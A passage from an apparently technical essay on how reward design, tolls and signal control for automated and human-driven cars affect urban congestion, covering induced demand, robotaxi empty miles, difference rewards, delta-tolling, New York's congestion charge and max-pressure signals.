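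A ratio of 1.30 means that perfect coordination would cut travel time by 23%. This ratio is for the worst amount of traffic on the Boston journey, so the saving over a whole day would be smaller. At most hours a city would gain little from removing the inefficiency, and human drivers already cause it. This weakens the argument that cities need to replace each car's own travel time with a reward for the whole network. Automated cars add to the inefficiency only to the extent that they change the equilibrium or fail to reach it. In the Ingolstadt simulation, total travel time fell slightly, but human drivers were worse off, which is a better reason for concern than the total.

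The price of anarchy can be low even when traffic is flowing badly. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) reports that in all three cities the ratio is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates in moderate traffic and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. Youn and colleagues' version of Pigou's example shows why. The wide road always takes 10 minutes, and the narrow road takes as many minutes as there are cars on it.

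| Cars | Average trip, user equilibrium | Average trip, system optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 1.33 |
| 20 | 10 minutes | 8.75 minutes | 1.14 |
| 100 | 10 minutes | 9.75 minutes | 1.03 |

Five cars all fit on the narrow road, so their routing can't be improved. With 100 cars, the narrow road can help only a few, and nearly everyone has a slow trip however a planner divides the traffic. A better routing reward would save the average driver 15 seconds, whereas reducing the traffic to five cars would halve the trip time.

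## How travel demand and a large fleet change the result

When driving gets faster or less tiring, some people drive farther, drive more often or give up the bus. Economists call the extra traffic *induced demand*. The routing examples left it out by assuming that the same people make the same trips whatever the roads are like, and so does any simulator that replays past trips, however realistic its cars are. Testing one car also doesn't show what happens when hundreds of cars with the same software react to the same event at once.

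Suppose 2,000 cars use a road each morning, and the trip takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. Automated cars then follow each other so closely that it takes 200 cars to add a minute. Suppose also that each minute saved attracts 100 more drivers.

| Situation | Cars | Minutes per trip | Total hours of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2,000 | 40 | 1,333 |
| After, same trips | 2,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
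| After, with new drivers | 2,667 | 33.3 | 1,481 |

If people make the same trips as before, automation saves each driver ten minutes. New drivers reduce that saving by a third. Every driver still arrives sooner than without automation, but total travel time is 11% higher because there are more drivers.

Total travel time is therefore a reliable objective only when the number of trips is fixed. If the number can change, a policy can lower the total by keeping people at home, much as some policies raised average speed by holding a car on the ramp. New trips benefit the people who make them, and a designer has to weigh that benefit against the emissions and noise of a third more driving.

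### Estimates of extra driving

The invented road has an unusually strong response. A 2026 review by Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly combined 195 estimates from 26 articles on automated cars and found an average rise of 5.95% in vehicle miles traveled, the total distance all vehicles cover (Nordqvist, 2026, *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*). The University of Texas at Arlington's *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag* (2026) puts the rise at about 5.3% for shared cars and 6.9% for non-shared ones.

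These results come mostly from models. The trade-press report *Autonomous Vehicles Could Create More Gridlock* (2026) calls the underlying studies empirical, but Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, classified them and found mainly simulations, artificial travel data and surveys from before ride-hailing became common. He argues that this inflates the estimates. Many of the models assume that automation makes travel cheaper or less of a burden, so they predict more travel.

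His objection casts more doubt on the size of the increase than on its direction, because people do respond to the cost of driving. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) cites research from Portland, Oregon, where a $6 daily parking fee reduced the share of people driving alone to the center from 62% to 46%.

Evidence from cars already on the road is harder to interpret. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin surveyed 978 people in the Austin area about five features, including adaptive cruise control and lane assistance. Drivers with any one of these features drove 5% to 11% more miles than drivers without it. McCahill (2022), in *Partially automated vehicles increase VMT*, points out that the study controlled for people's natural tendencies more than earlier work did. But one of the five features was the backup camera, which seems unlikely to make anyone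 drive hundreds of extra miles a year. Part of the difference is probably because people who drive a lot buy better-equipped cars.

Extra miles of travel may not increase delay if automated cars also increase road capacity. SMU's *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion* describes a model of the Dallas–Fort Worth area in which a fully driverless fleet reduces traffic delay by 33% by 2045. The size of such a gain depends on how many extra trips the model allows for.

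### Miles without a passenger

An automated taxi can add traffic even if nobody travels more, because it drives empty between customers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has to report these miles to California's utilities commission. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyzes the reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles. It counts a mile as empty if the car was waiting for a request, repositioning or on its way to a pickup.

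In the first month, 64% of the miles were empty. The share then fell and has stayed between 43% and 45% since mid-2025. For the whole period, it was 46%. Abdelhalim cites a single 2019 estimate of more than 40% for ordinary ride-hailing. That estimate does not cover the same cities and months, so it shows only that the two services have roughly similar shares of empty miles.

If 44% of a robotaxi's miles are empty, it drives almost 0.8 empty miles for each mile with a passenger. The effect on traffic depends on how the passenger would otherwise have traveled. Someone who leaves a private car at home replaces each vehicle mile with about 1.8, ignoring any search for parking. Someone who switches from Uber changes traffic little, and someone who switches from a bus adds all 1.8 miles.

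The dispatch program's reward can make this worse. If an operator scores dispatch only on how long passengers wait, ignoring the traffic that empty cars add, the best policy spreads empty cars around the city so that one is always close.

The usual reply is that better dispatch and pooling, in which strangers share a ride, could offset the extra miles. Riggs cites the falling share of empty miles in Waymo's data and argues that researchers should treat robotaxi fleets as systems that adapt as they grow. Empty driving did fall, from about 5.1 miles per trip to 2.8, and by the end of 2025 a car waited about 18 minutes between trips, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period.

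However, part of the fall in the empty share came from longer rides. The reported shares imply that the average ride grew from about 2.9 to 3.6 miles. If rides had stayed at 2.9 miles, the empty share at the end would have been about 49%. The share has also stopped falling, even though the service kept expanding.

Pooling could achieve more, but only if it became very common. With 44% of miles empty, each occupied mile has to replace about 1.8 miles of private driving to break even, so most rides would need to combine two parties who would otherwise have driven separately. Waymo's trips carried about 1.4 passengers on average throughout the period, and many of those passengers presumably knew each other and would have shared a car anyway. In the 2026 review, shared cars still increased total driving, but by less. The evidence so far suggests that shared fleets can limit the added miles, but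 it doesn't suggest that they cancel them.

### Circling to avoid a parking fee

A privately owned automated car also has to go somewhere after it drops off its passenger. Millard-Ball modeled 86,453 daily car trips to downtown San Francisco and assumed that each car would choose the cheapest option until its owner needed it again. The table shows the results for electric cars.

| What the car does | Share of trips | Average cost per hour |
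|---|---|---|
| Parks as before, mostly for free | 39% | $0.00 |
| Circles on the streets | 40% | $0.48 |
| Drives to free street parking | 13% | $0.22 |
| Returns home | 8% | $0.20 |

An hour of circling costs just $0.48 in traffic moving at 2 km/h, because a car that covers less distance costs less to run. At 14 km/h, the average on downtown main roads in the afternoon peak, it would cost $1.98, and only 6% of cars would circle.

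Millard-Ball simulated cars that turned into the slowest street at each intersection, to see whether they could reach such low speeds. The cars did not communicate, but they soon gathered on the same streets and slowed each other down. With about 4,000 of them, less than 15% of the number that need parking at the busiest time, speeds fell below 2 km/h. A test with one such car in ordinary traffic would put the cost of circling at nearly $2 an hour and show little of the congestion that thousands create. The reward here is the owner's money, and circling becomes cheap when thousands of cars follow the same rule.

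Cheaper parking also attracts more drivers. Over all trips, the average cost falls from $4.66 to $0.48. Millard-Ball used a standard estimate of how drivers respond to parking prices, an elasticity of −0.3:

(4.66 / 0.48)^0.3 ≈ 1.98

The number of trips therefore rises by 98%. Extra driving after the drop-off adds another 8%, so total vehicle travel to, from and within downtown rises by 106%. Other assumptions about prices and drivers' responses give increases of 62% to 152%.

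The calculation applies the price response to every trip, although 39% of trips already have free parking and would become no cheaper. If only the other trips respond, the formula gives about 59% more trips instead of 98%. The calculation also applies estimates from ordinary price changes to a 90% fall in price. Millard-Ball calls his result an illustration, not a prediction, and notes that it leaves out the effects of road congestion and the responses of parking operators and city governments.

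### A fleet in a power outage

Cars with the same policy can also have problems at the same time for reasons unrelated to saving money. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

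According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that they can proceed. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. In a larger outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

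Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that traffic lights began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their normal level, and at about 5:55 the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The total includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, so fewer than 1,593 were due to dark signals. These are the company's own figures, and it argued in the same filing that the outage called for no new rules.

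Such a backlog can appear suddenly as a fleet grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. A hundred cars send at most ten requests a minute, so each gets a prompt answer. With 800 cars, requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. The queue grows until 400 cars are waiting and the other 400 send 40 requests a minute, the most the staff can answer. Each request then takes ten minutes to answer. In any such system, a fleet that works well at one size can face long waits at a larger size, even if the policy stays the same.

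Human drivers also handle dark signals badly, and Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the disabled lights and the scale of the outage. But human drivers hesitate for different lengths of time and do not all depend on the same office for an answer.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests. In the example, if each car sent a request every 25 minutes instead of every ten, 800 cars would send at most 32 requests a minute and the staff could keep up.

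Waymo has not published its training objective, so outsiders cannot tell whether a reward was at fault. The cars' caution could have come from a learned policy or from a rule that engineers wrote by hand. The company blames a backlog of confirmation requests, which could occur with either.

The outage is relevant to how a designer should train a car to decide when to ask for help. Suppose the reward deducts 30 seconds for each request, because that is how long an answer takes in testing. During a blackout, an answer might take ten minutes, and the waiting car might block an intersection. The designer could correct the deduction only by simulating a large fleet that shares a limited staff, including days when many signals fail at once.

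### Eco-driving in three cities

Using the same policy in many cars can also be useful. In *eco-driving*, a car approaches a traffic light in a way that avoids stopping and hard acceleration, for instance by slowing early so that it arrives when the light is green. In *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) simulated eco-driving at about 6,000 intersections in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco, under a million combinations of traffic, weather and other conditions.

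Each car's reward combined its speed, whether it had stopped and its carbon dioxide emissions. The reward did not cover neighboring intersections, so the researchers checked the trained policies afterward. They rejected any policy that let fewer cars through the intersection, lengthened waits at the one before it, or sent more extra cars to the next one than it had room for. Where no trained policy met these limits, the researchers kept ordinary human driving and counted no savings.

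If all cars used eco-driving, emissions at intersections would fall by 11% to 22%. With only 10% of cars doing so, the saving would be a quarter to a half as large, partly because human drivers behind them would also drive more smoothly.

The best places to use the policy changed with the number of cars using it. At each level of adoption, a fifth of the intersections produced about 70% of the savings, but that fifth was largely made up of different intersections at each level. Longer green phases were associated with smaller savings when few cars were eco-driving and with larger savings when all were. A city that uses a small trial to decide where to install the necessary roadside transmitters could therefore put many of them in the wrong places.

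Jayawardana and colleagues also considered projected growth in travel and the spread of electric and hybrid cars, and report that the effect of eco-driving remains significant. But projections of travel growth may not include the extra trips that smoother intersections would attract.

A rough calculation shows how much such trips could matter. If a third of a city's driving emissions occur at intersections with traffic lights, eco-driving would reduce the total by about 4% to 7%. If total driving also rose by 5.95%, emissions would end up between about 2% lower and 2% higher than before, because the extra miles add emissions everywhere and eco-driving saves them only at intersections. The 5.95% figure is for automated cars, but eco-driving needs only driver assistance, so the actual increase could be quite different. The savings would also shrink as traffic grew, since Jayawardana and colleagues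 found smaller percentage reductions at busier intersections.

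## Difference rewards and road tolls

One way to stop cars from ignoring the delay they cause others is to give every car the total travel time of the whole city as its reward, but the effect of one car's route on that total is hard to detect. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) looked for a reward that avoids both problems. They were working on data networks at NASA, but the same mathematics applies to cars.

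### Two demands on a local reward

Wolpert and Tumer call a set of rewards *factored* if a change in one agent's behavior raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the global objective. They also want each reward to be *learnable*, meaning it responds mainly to the agent's own actions and only weakly to other agents' actions.

Suppose ten drivers choose between a wide road that always takes an hour and a narrow road that takes k/10 hours when k drivers use it, a small version of Pigou's example. With five drivers on each road, the total is 7.5 hours. A driver who moves from the wide road to the narrow one cuts the trip from 60 minutes to 36, but adds six minutes to each of five other trips, so the total rises by six minutes. The driver's own reward has gone up while the global objective has gone down, so selfish rewards are not factored. Drivers who follow them keep moving until all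 ten are on the narrow road and the total is ten hours. (The tenth driver gains nothing by moving, so the group could also stop at nine, with a total of 9.1 hours.)

Selfish rewards fail this test even though the ten travel times add up to the global objective. Wolpert and Tumer stress this because a designer could easily assume that good private scores must add up to a good score for the group.

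A shared reward is factored by definition, since each agent's reward is the global objective, but it is noisy. Suppose a city's drivers spend 500,000 hours on the road each day, and the total varies by about 5,000 hours from day to day. If one of a car's two routes adds half an hour more to the total than the other, the car would have to take each route on about 200 million days before the difference between the averages was as large as its typical error. Sharing rewards only among nearby cars would reduce the noise but leave out delays farther away.

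### Removing one driver from the total

The *difference reward* of agent i compares the global objective with what it would have been without that agent:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)

Here z describes what all agents do, z₋ᵢ describes the same situation with agent i removed, and G is the global objective, where higher values are better. Wolpert and Tumer call the difference reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees what his town would be like if he had never been born.

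The proof that difference rewards are factored takes two lines. If agent i changes its behavior so that z becomes z′, the situation without it stays the same, and therefore

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = [G(z′) − G(z₋ᵢ)] − [G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ)] = G(z′) − G(z)

The agent's reward changes by exactly as much as the global objective. The subtraction also makes the reward easier to learn from, because delays on roads the agent does not affect appear in both terms and cancel.

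For the ten drivers, G is minus the total hours. The k drivers on the narrow road spend k²/10 hours between them, and without one of them the others would spend (k − 1)²/10. The difference reward for using the narrow road is therefore −(2k − 1)/10, and for the wide road it is −1.

| Driver joining the narrow road | Own time (hours) | Delay to others (hours) | Difference reward | Total for all ten (hours) |
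|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 9.1 |
| 5th | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.9 | 7.5 |
| 6th | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 7.6 |
| 10th | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1.9 | 10.0 |

The fifth driver would score −0.9 on the narrow road and −1 on the wide one, and so takes the narrow road. The sixth would score −1.1 on the narrow road, and so stays on the wide one. The total travel time is then 7.5 hours, the lowest possible.

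The proof covers changes by one agent at a time. If the total would fall only when two drivers switched together, neither has a reason to switch first, and the group can settle on a suboptimal arrangement. The proof also requires that the agent's action not affect the second term. A car that joins a queue at 7:30 still delays people at 7:45, and other drivers may respond by leaving earlier the next day. Wolpert and Tumer therefore remove everything the action affects, including later events. In practice a designer can only estimate what the action affects, so the reward is only approximately factored.

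### From one driver to a toll

A toll can make the same correction. If v cars use a road and each needs t(v) hours, one more car raises the total by

(v + 1) × t(v + 1) − v × t(v) = t(v + 1) + v × [t(v + 1) − t(v)]

The first term on the right is the new driver's own travel time, which a selfish driver already counts. The second is the delay to the v others, and a toll equal to that delay makes the driver count it too. In heavy traffic one car changes the travel time only slightly, so the bracket is close to the slope t′(v), and the toll becomes

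toll = v × t′(v)

Economists call this the *marginal-cost toll*. On the narrow road, it charges the kth driver k/10 hours, while the difference reward deducts (k − 1)/10. The two corrections differ by six minutes with ten drivers and by 3.6 seconds with 1,000 drivers on a road of the same kind.

Wolpert and Tumer treat tolls as a special case of replacing an agent's goal. A toll keeps the driver's own goal and adds a charge to it. This suits people because nobody can rewrite their rewards. The designer of an automated car can put the delay the car causes others directly into its reward, so no payment is needed.

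### Data packets and Braess's paradox

Wolpert and Tumer tested their reward on simulated networks of five to eighteen routers, the machines that pass along data packets. The cost of passing through a router rose with its recent traffic. One group of routers knew the current load everywhere and sent each packet along the lowest-cost path, while the other learned from an approximate difference reward. The researchers then added links to see whether average costs would rise, as they do in Braess's paradox.

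| Network and traffic | Cheapest path, before | Cheapest path, after new links | Difference reward, before | Difference reward, after new links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braess-type network, light traffic | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| Same network, four times the traffic | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |
| Small network, two sources | 8.07 | 10.40 | 8.07 | 7.88 |
| Larger network with more choices | 165.4 | 197.7 | 166.0 | 165.6 |

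Across 26 combinations of network, cost formula and traffic, adding links raised the average cost 18 times for the lowest-cost-path routers and five times for the routers with difference rewards. Wolpert and Tumer report that the largest cost difference between the two methods was 32%, but one pair of their results, 8.35 and 5.93, gives 41%.

These results support the reward well, but they are weaker evidence that agents can learn it by themselves. The learning method looked up the most similar past situation, and for about half of the decisions the researchers replaced this lookup with an exact calculation based on full knowledge of every router's load. Without that help, the learners only matched the cheapest-path routers on a Braess-type network and did worse on the larger one.

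### Tolls that follow the traffic

An exact marginal-cost toll is also hard to calculate. Sharon, Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks*, point out that it requires knowing in advance how much each car will delay the others, which depends on future traffic and on what would have happened without that car. They propose a much simpler rule, *delta-tolling*, for each road:

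toll = β × (current travel time − travel time on the empty road)

If a road takes 10 minutes when empty and 15 now, and β is 4, the toll is worth 20 minutes of driving. The rule needs no forecast and no information from other roads.

Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, this is exactly the marginal-cost toll. The formula gives a travel time of t(v) = T + a × v^β, where T is the time on the empty road and a is a constant. The marginal-cost toll is then

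v × t′(v) = v × β × a × v^(β−1) = β × a × v^β = β × [t(v) − T]

The proof assumes that the exponent β is the same on every road.

Tolls that react immediately can make traffic swing between roads. When drivers planning a trip see that the narrow road is empty and free, they all take it. The next group sees a full road with a high toll and avoids it, which leaves it empty again. Sharon and colleagues therefore move the toll only a small part of the way toward its new value at each update. In their simulations, moving it about 0.01% of the way worked best.

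They tested the rule on a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and on downtown Austin. One traffic model used the formula above. The other also simulated queues, so cars waiting for a full road could block the roads leading to it.

| City | Traffic model | Average trip without tolls | With the best β tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | Formula | 20.74 minutes | 19.95 minutes |
| Sioux Falls | Queues | 24.74 minutes | 19.92 minutes |
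| Austin | Formula | 21.92 minutes | 21.78 minutes |
| Austin | Queues | 20.67 minutes | 15.64 minutes |

Sharon and colleagues report travel-time savings of 24% and 32% with queues, but those figures are how much longer trips took without tolls than with them. As shares of the travel time without tolls, the savings are 19% and 24%.

In the formula model, the tolls brought traffic to the system optimum but saved little, under 1% in Austin, so selfish routing was already close to optimal. The more realistic model with queues showed a much larger benefit. But its drivers picked a new route at every intersection from current travel times and could not foresee queues, so part of the benefit may come from correcting poor predictions. The simulated drivers also knew every toll, always chose the cheapest route, and could not cancel a trip or leave at another time.

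The best toll also depends on demand. In another example from the same paper, the wide road takes an hour to one destination and half an hour to a second, while the narrow road serves both. The best toll on the narrow road is worth 30 minutes if more than half of the drivers are going to the first destination and 15 minutes if fewer than a quarter are, so no fixed toll is best in both cases.

In a longer article, *Network-wide adaptive tolling for connected and automated vehicles*, Sharon, Levin and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that they gave up a general guarantee of optimality to get a rule that needs only travel times. They cite studies in which marginal-cost tolls made traffic worse because planners had calculated them as if demand and capacity were fixed, when both were uncertain.

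### Three things a toll setter has to know

Nobody can observe the traffic that would have occurred without a particular car, so every difference reward and every marginal-cost toll depends on a model of that traffic. *Distributed Dynamic Pricing of Multiscale Transportation Networks* (2019) presents this as a small problem. It proves that each toll depends only on local conditions and that traffic in its model settles around the system optimum. Local information is enough if traffic on one road does not slow traffic on another. But a queue that spills back through an intersection can delay drivers who are not on the tolled road.

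The designer also has to choose the right global objective, because a difference reward reproduces any flaw in it. If the objective is average speed, the automated car on the ramp gets a difference reward of −1.2 for waiting and −3 for merging, measured against the 25 m/s that the highway cars would average without it. The car still blocks the ramp because waiting has the higher reward.

The difference reward also has the flaw that induced demand exposes in total travel time. An agent that makes no trip gets a difference reward of 0, while the best trip in the ten-driver example gets −0.9. A program that learned from this reward would cancel every trip unless the designer added what each trip is worth. With a toll, the designer doesn't need to know what trips are worth, because drivers know this for their own trips and can compare it with the time and the charge.

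One difficulty with tolls is that people value time differently. Suppose the average driver values an hour at $20, so a toll worth half an hour is $10. Someone who values an hour at $60 will pay it to save ten minutes, but someone who values an hour at $10 will pay it only to save a full hour. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) notes that when drivers value time differently, marginal-cost tolls no longer lead to the system optimum. It also cites research showing that such tolls can create perverse incentives.

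Delta-tolling requires only drivers' average value of time, and in the simulations with queues it still worked when that value varied among drivers in line with American incomes. But Sharon and colleagues measured success in those simulations in money, which gives an hour saved by a high earner more weight than one saved by a low earner. Counting hours equally is also a choice, and it can favor a different routing. METRANS, a transportation research center in California, describes an algorithm that estimates an unknown value of time from people's responses to changing prices. The researchers tested it on people who chose routes on a computer screen.

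The ten drivers benefit from the toll only if the revenue comes back to them. At the best split, five of them each pay a toll worth half an hour. Those 2.5 hours plus 7.5 hours of driving make ten hours, the same total as without a toll. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* cites a proof that marginal-cost tolls bring no improvement in any network with linear travel times if the toll counts as a cost. Sharon and colleagues assume that the revenue does return to drivers, for instance through lower taxes.

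### Paying passengers to take the slower road

Charging only automated cars avoids tolling everyone, but it changes who gains. Suppose 30% of the cars on Pigou's two roads are automated and all of them take the wide road. Human drivers then fill the narrow road, which takes 42 minutes. The average trip falls from 60 minutes to 47.4, but passengers in automated cars still travel for an hour. Each of them could save 18 minutes by switching, so they would want a discount worth at least that much time to them.

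Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy*, design such discounts for an automated ride service. They ask customers to choose between routes with different prices and travel times, and use the answers to estimate how each person trades time for money. They then set a price for every route, assuming that human drivers will take the fastest one available. Customers can also decide not to travel, so the objective rewards both serving more of them and reducing the average travel time. The service must also earn a minimum profit.

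This replaces a single average value of time with individual estimates, and it states the objective openly. It still relies on a traffic model to predict where everyone will go, and on an operator willing to reduce congestion once the profit target is met. If a company could earn more by selling the fastest route to the highest bidder, a regulator or a contract would have to prevent it from doing so.

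Kalabić and colleagues studied payments for smoothing traffic on a single road, assuming that all operators respond equally to an offer. Their simulated program could pay up to a fifth of the vehicles to cooperate. When it minimized the square of traffic density, the cars ended up nearly as bunched as they did without control. When it minimized a measure that gives more weight to large-scale bunching, they spread out almost evenly. Both measures favor even traffic, so knowing that goal was not enough to choose between them. The successful version also needed more flow than one lane can carry, and the researchers suggest a dedicated lane.

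Ma and Mehr (2023), in *Learning to Influence Vehicles' Routing in Mixed-Autonomy Networks*, use no payments. Every ten minutes, a learned policy changes the gaps between automated cars on each road, which changes the road's capacity and so the routes that drivers prefer. The reward is minus the total travel time. One central program makes all the decisions, so it doesn't have to separate its effect from that of other learners. In simulations on Braess-type networks, the policy kept at least one route free of congestion. But the gaps ranged from 1 to 10 meters at 30 meters per second, so even the widest lasted only a third of a second, while the production cars in the string-stability tests followed at 0.8 seconds or more.

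### New York's congestion charge

Since January 5, 2025, New York has charged vehicles for entering Manhattan south of 60th Street, except on the highways along the edge. Most cars pay $9 once a day from 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays and 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on weekends, and $2.25 at other times. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and buses, collects the money.

The main official figures come from the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026). Adam Schmidt of the Citizens Budget Commission, a research group that follows the city's finances, presented the most recent outside analysis in June 2026 in the Transportation Research Board's webinar *New York City Congestion Pricing*.

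| Measure | Analysis | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the zone | MTA | −11% |
| Vehicles entering per day | Citizens Budget Commission | −8% to −14% |
| Distance driven in the zone | MTA | −7.1% |
| Speed in the zone and on the edge highways | MTA | +4.6% |
| Speed of taxi and ride-hail trips inside the zone | Citizens Budget Commission | +1% |
| Morning speed on bridges and tunnels into the zone | MTA | +23% |

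The two figures for entries are not independent, because Schmidt used the MTA's own counts. Both also depend on an estimate of how many vehicles would have entered without the toll. His figures use October 2023 traffic, adjusted for the season, as the baseline. The MTA stopped updating the comparison after the first year.

The speeds inside the zone come from different data. Schmidt used the taxi commission's trip records, in which the average rose from 8.45 to 8.50 mph. That saves about five seconds on a two-mile ride, whereas the MTA's percentage would save more than half a minute. The MTA's figure includes the highways, which may explain part of the gap. Schmidt's group belongs to a coalition that supports the charge, so it had little reason to understate the gain. The improvement is clearer on the way into Manhattan. The MTA's anniversary press release, *Less Traffic, Better Transit*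 (2026), gives it as "as much as 51%", but that is the best case, and the morning average is 23%.

The strongest evidence that drivers respond to the price is when they enter. Schmidt found a spike in vehicles just before 5 a.m. and another at 9 p.m., and both persisted. A general decline in driving would not produce spikes around the times the price changes.

These jumps also show how a flat charge differs from a marginal-cost toll. A car that enters at 8:55 p.m. pays four times as much as one that enters at 9:05, though the two cause about the same delay. Because a car pays only once a day, a driver who goes straight to a garage pays as much as one who circles for five hours. An automated car programmed to save its owner money would therefore have no reason to stop circling except its running costs. *Pricing Urban Transportation Networks* (2018), from California's transport department,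 Caltrans, lists this as a drawback of charging at the boundary and describes research on a per-minute charge inside the zone.

A flat charge can still match the average delay a vehicle causes. *Evaluating congestion pricing schemes using agent-based passenger and freight microsimulation* (2023) estimates the marginal-cost toll for all traffic in a simulated zone and divides it by the number of vehicles, which gives $2.65 for a car. New York did not set its price this way. State law required the program to support $15 billion of transit projects, so the program aims to raise revenue as well as reduce congestion and emissions. The results in Manhattan are good evidence that a charge reduces traffic, but they do not test a toll that matches the delay each driver causes.

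Charles Komanoff, an independent analyst who supports the charge, told the same webinar that taxis and app-based cars account for nearly half of the miles driven in the zone. Their passengers pay a surcharge per trip, which is $4.25 for an Uber or Lyft, including an older fee. He proposes 30 cents a minute instead, which would lower the surcharge for rides that spend less than about 14 minutes in the zone and raise it for longer ones. His own traffic model predicts that this change and a similar one for taxis would increase the charge's effect on speeds from 4.3% to 6.4% with the same revenue. With a per-minute rate, the charge per mile also rises automatically with congestion, because a mile takes 12 minutes at 5 mph and three at 20 mph. Komanoff suggests that other cities could start with fleets that already record their movements, possibly including Waymo's. If the charge also covered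 driving without a passenger, the operator would pay for that time.

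## How far a local reward needs to look

A simpler alternative to difference rewards and exact tolls is to score each car or traffic signal on what happens to it and its near neighbors. Whether this is enough depends on how far the effects of a decision spread. One well-known rule for traffic signals uses information from only one road ahead, yet has a guarantee that covers the whole network.

### Max-pressure control

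*Max pressure* is a rule for deciding which movements at an intersection get a green light. Pravin Varaiya adapted it in 2013 from a 1992 method for sending data through radio networks. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers 90 studies of the rule and its variants.

A movement is one way through the intersection, such as a left turn from one road into another. The controller counts the cars waiting to make the movement and subtracts the queues on the road they would enter, each multiplied by the share of arriving cars that join it:

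weight = cars waiting − sum of (share joining a downstream queue × length of that queue)

Suppose 20 cars are waiting to drive straight on. On the next road, 10 cars are queuing to turn left, 20 to go straight and none to turn right, and 30%, 40% and 30% of arriving cars join these queues, respectively. The downstream part is 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 11, so the weight is 20 − 11 = 9.

A *phase* is a set of movements that get a green light together. A phase's pressure is the sum of its movements' weights, each multiplied by the rate at which cars can make that movement. At regular intervals, the controller gives the green light to the phase with the highest pressure.

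Varaiya proved that max pressure keeps the average total queue bounded whenever any controller could do so with a little capacity to spare. *Throughput Optimal Distributed Traffic Signal Control* (2014) defines the demand a network can handle so broadly that this comparison includes controllers with perfect knowledge of future arrivals. Max pressure uses only the nearby queues, the turning shares and the discharge rates, so it needs no forecast or central computer.

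### Why one road ahead is enough

The proof follows the sum of the squares of all queues in the network. If one car moves from a queue of x cars to a queue of y cars, this sum changes by

(x − 1)² − x² + (y + 1)² − y² = −2(x − y) + 2

When one vehicle moves from a queue of 30 to a queue of 20, the sum of the two squares falls from 1,300 to 1,282. No other queue changes, so the effect on the network-wide measure depends only on these two neighboring queues, and mainly on the pressure, x − y. A signal that picks its highest pressure therefore does nearly the most it can, at that moment, to reduce the measure for the whole network.

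The rest of the proof compares max pressure with an imaginary schedule. If the network has capacity to spare, some fixed mix of phases would shorten long queues on average. Max pressure does at least as well on the main part of the change, which leads to

expected change in the sum of squares ≤ k − ε × size of the queues

where k and ε are positive constants. Adding this up over many steps cancels the intermediate values, as it does in potential-based shaping. The sum of squares can't fall below zero, so in the long run the average size of the queues can't exceed k/ε.

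Distant congestion still affects a signal's decision because it travels back through the queues. Suppose a main road has queues of 30, 20 and 30 cars in a row, cars leave all queues at the same rate, and each signal could instead serve a side street with a pressure of 5. The first signal has a pressure of 30 − 20 = 10 on the main road and turns green. The second has 20 − 30 = −10 and stays red. After ten cars have moved forward, the queues are 20, 30 and 30. The first signal's pressure is now −10, so it switches to the side street. The third queue caused this switch by keeping the second signal red while the second queue filled, even though the first signal never measures the third queue.

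*PointQ model of an arterial network* (2015) simulated a city road with 270 extra cars an hour diverted from a freeway. Compared with the road's original fixed signal timing, which was not adjusted for the extra cars, max pressure reduced the average number of queued cars from 200 to 75 and the trip between two freeway ramps from 650 to 475 seconds.

Bounded queues can still be long, because ε shrinks as demand approaches capacity and the limit k/ε can become very large. Using max pressure at every intersection also doesn't guarantee the lowest total travel time. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation of a real 33-intersection network that compared a delay-based version of the rule with fixed timing. The rule reduced total travel time by 8.2% when used at all 33 intersections, 10.4% at eight, and 11.4%, the best result, at 20. A search program chose the groups of eight and 20 by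 testing many combinations in the same simulated network, so their advantage over using the rule everywhere could be smaller under other traffic.

### Roads that fill up

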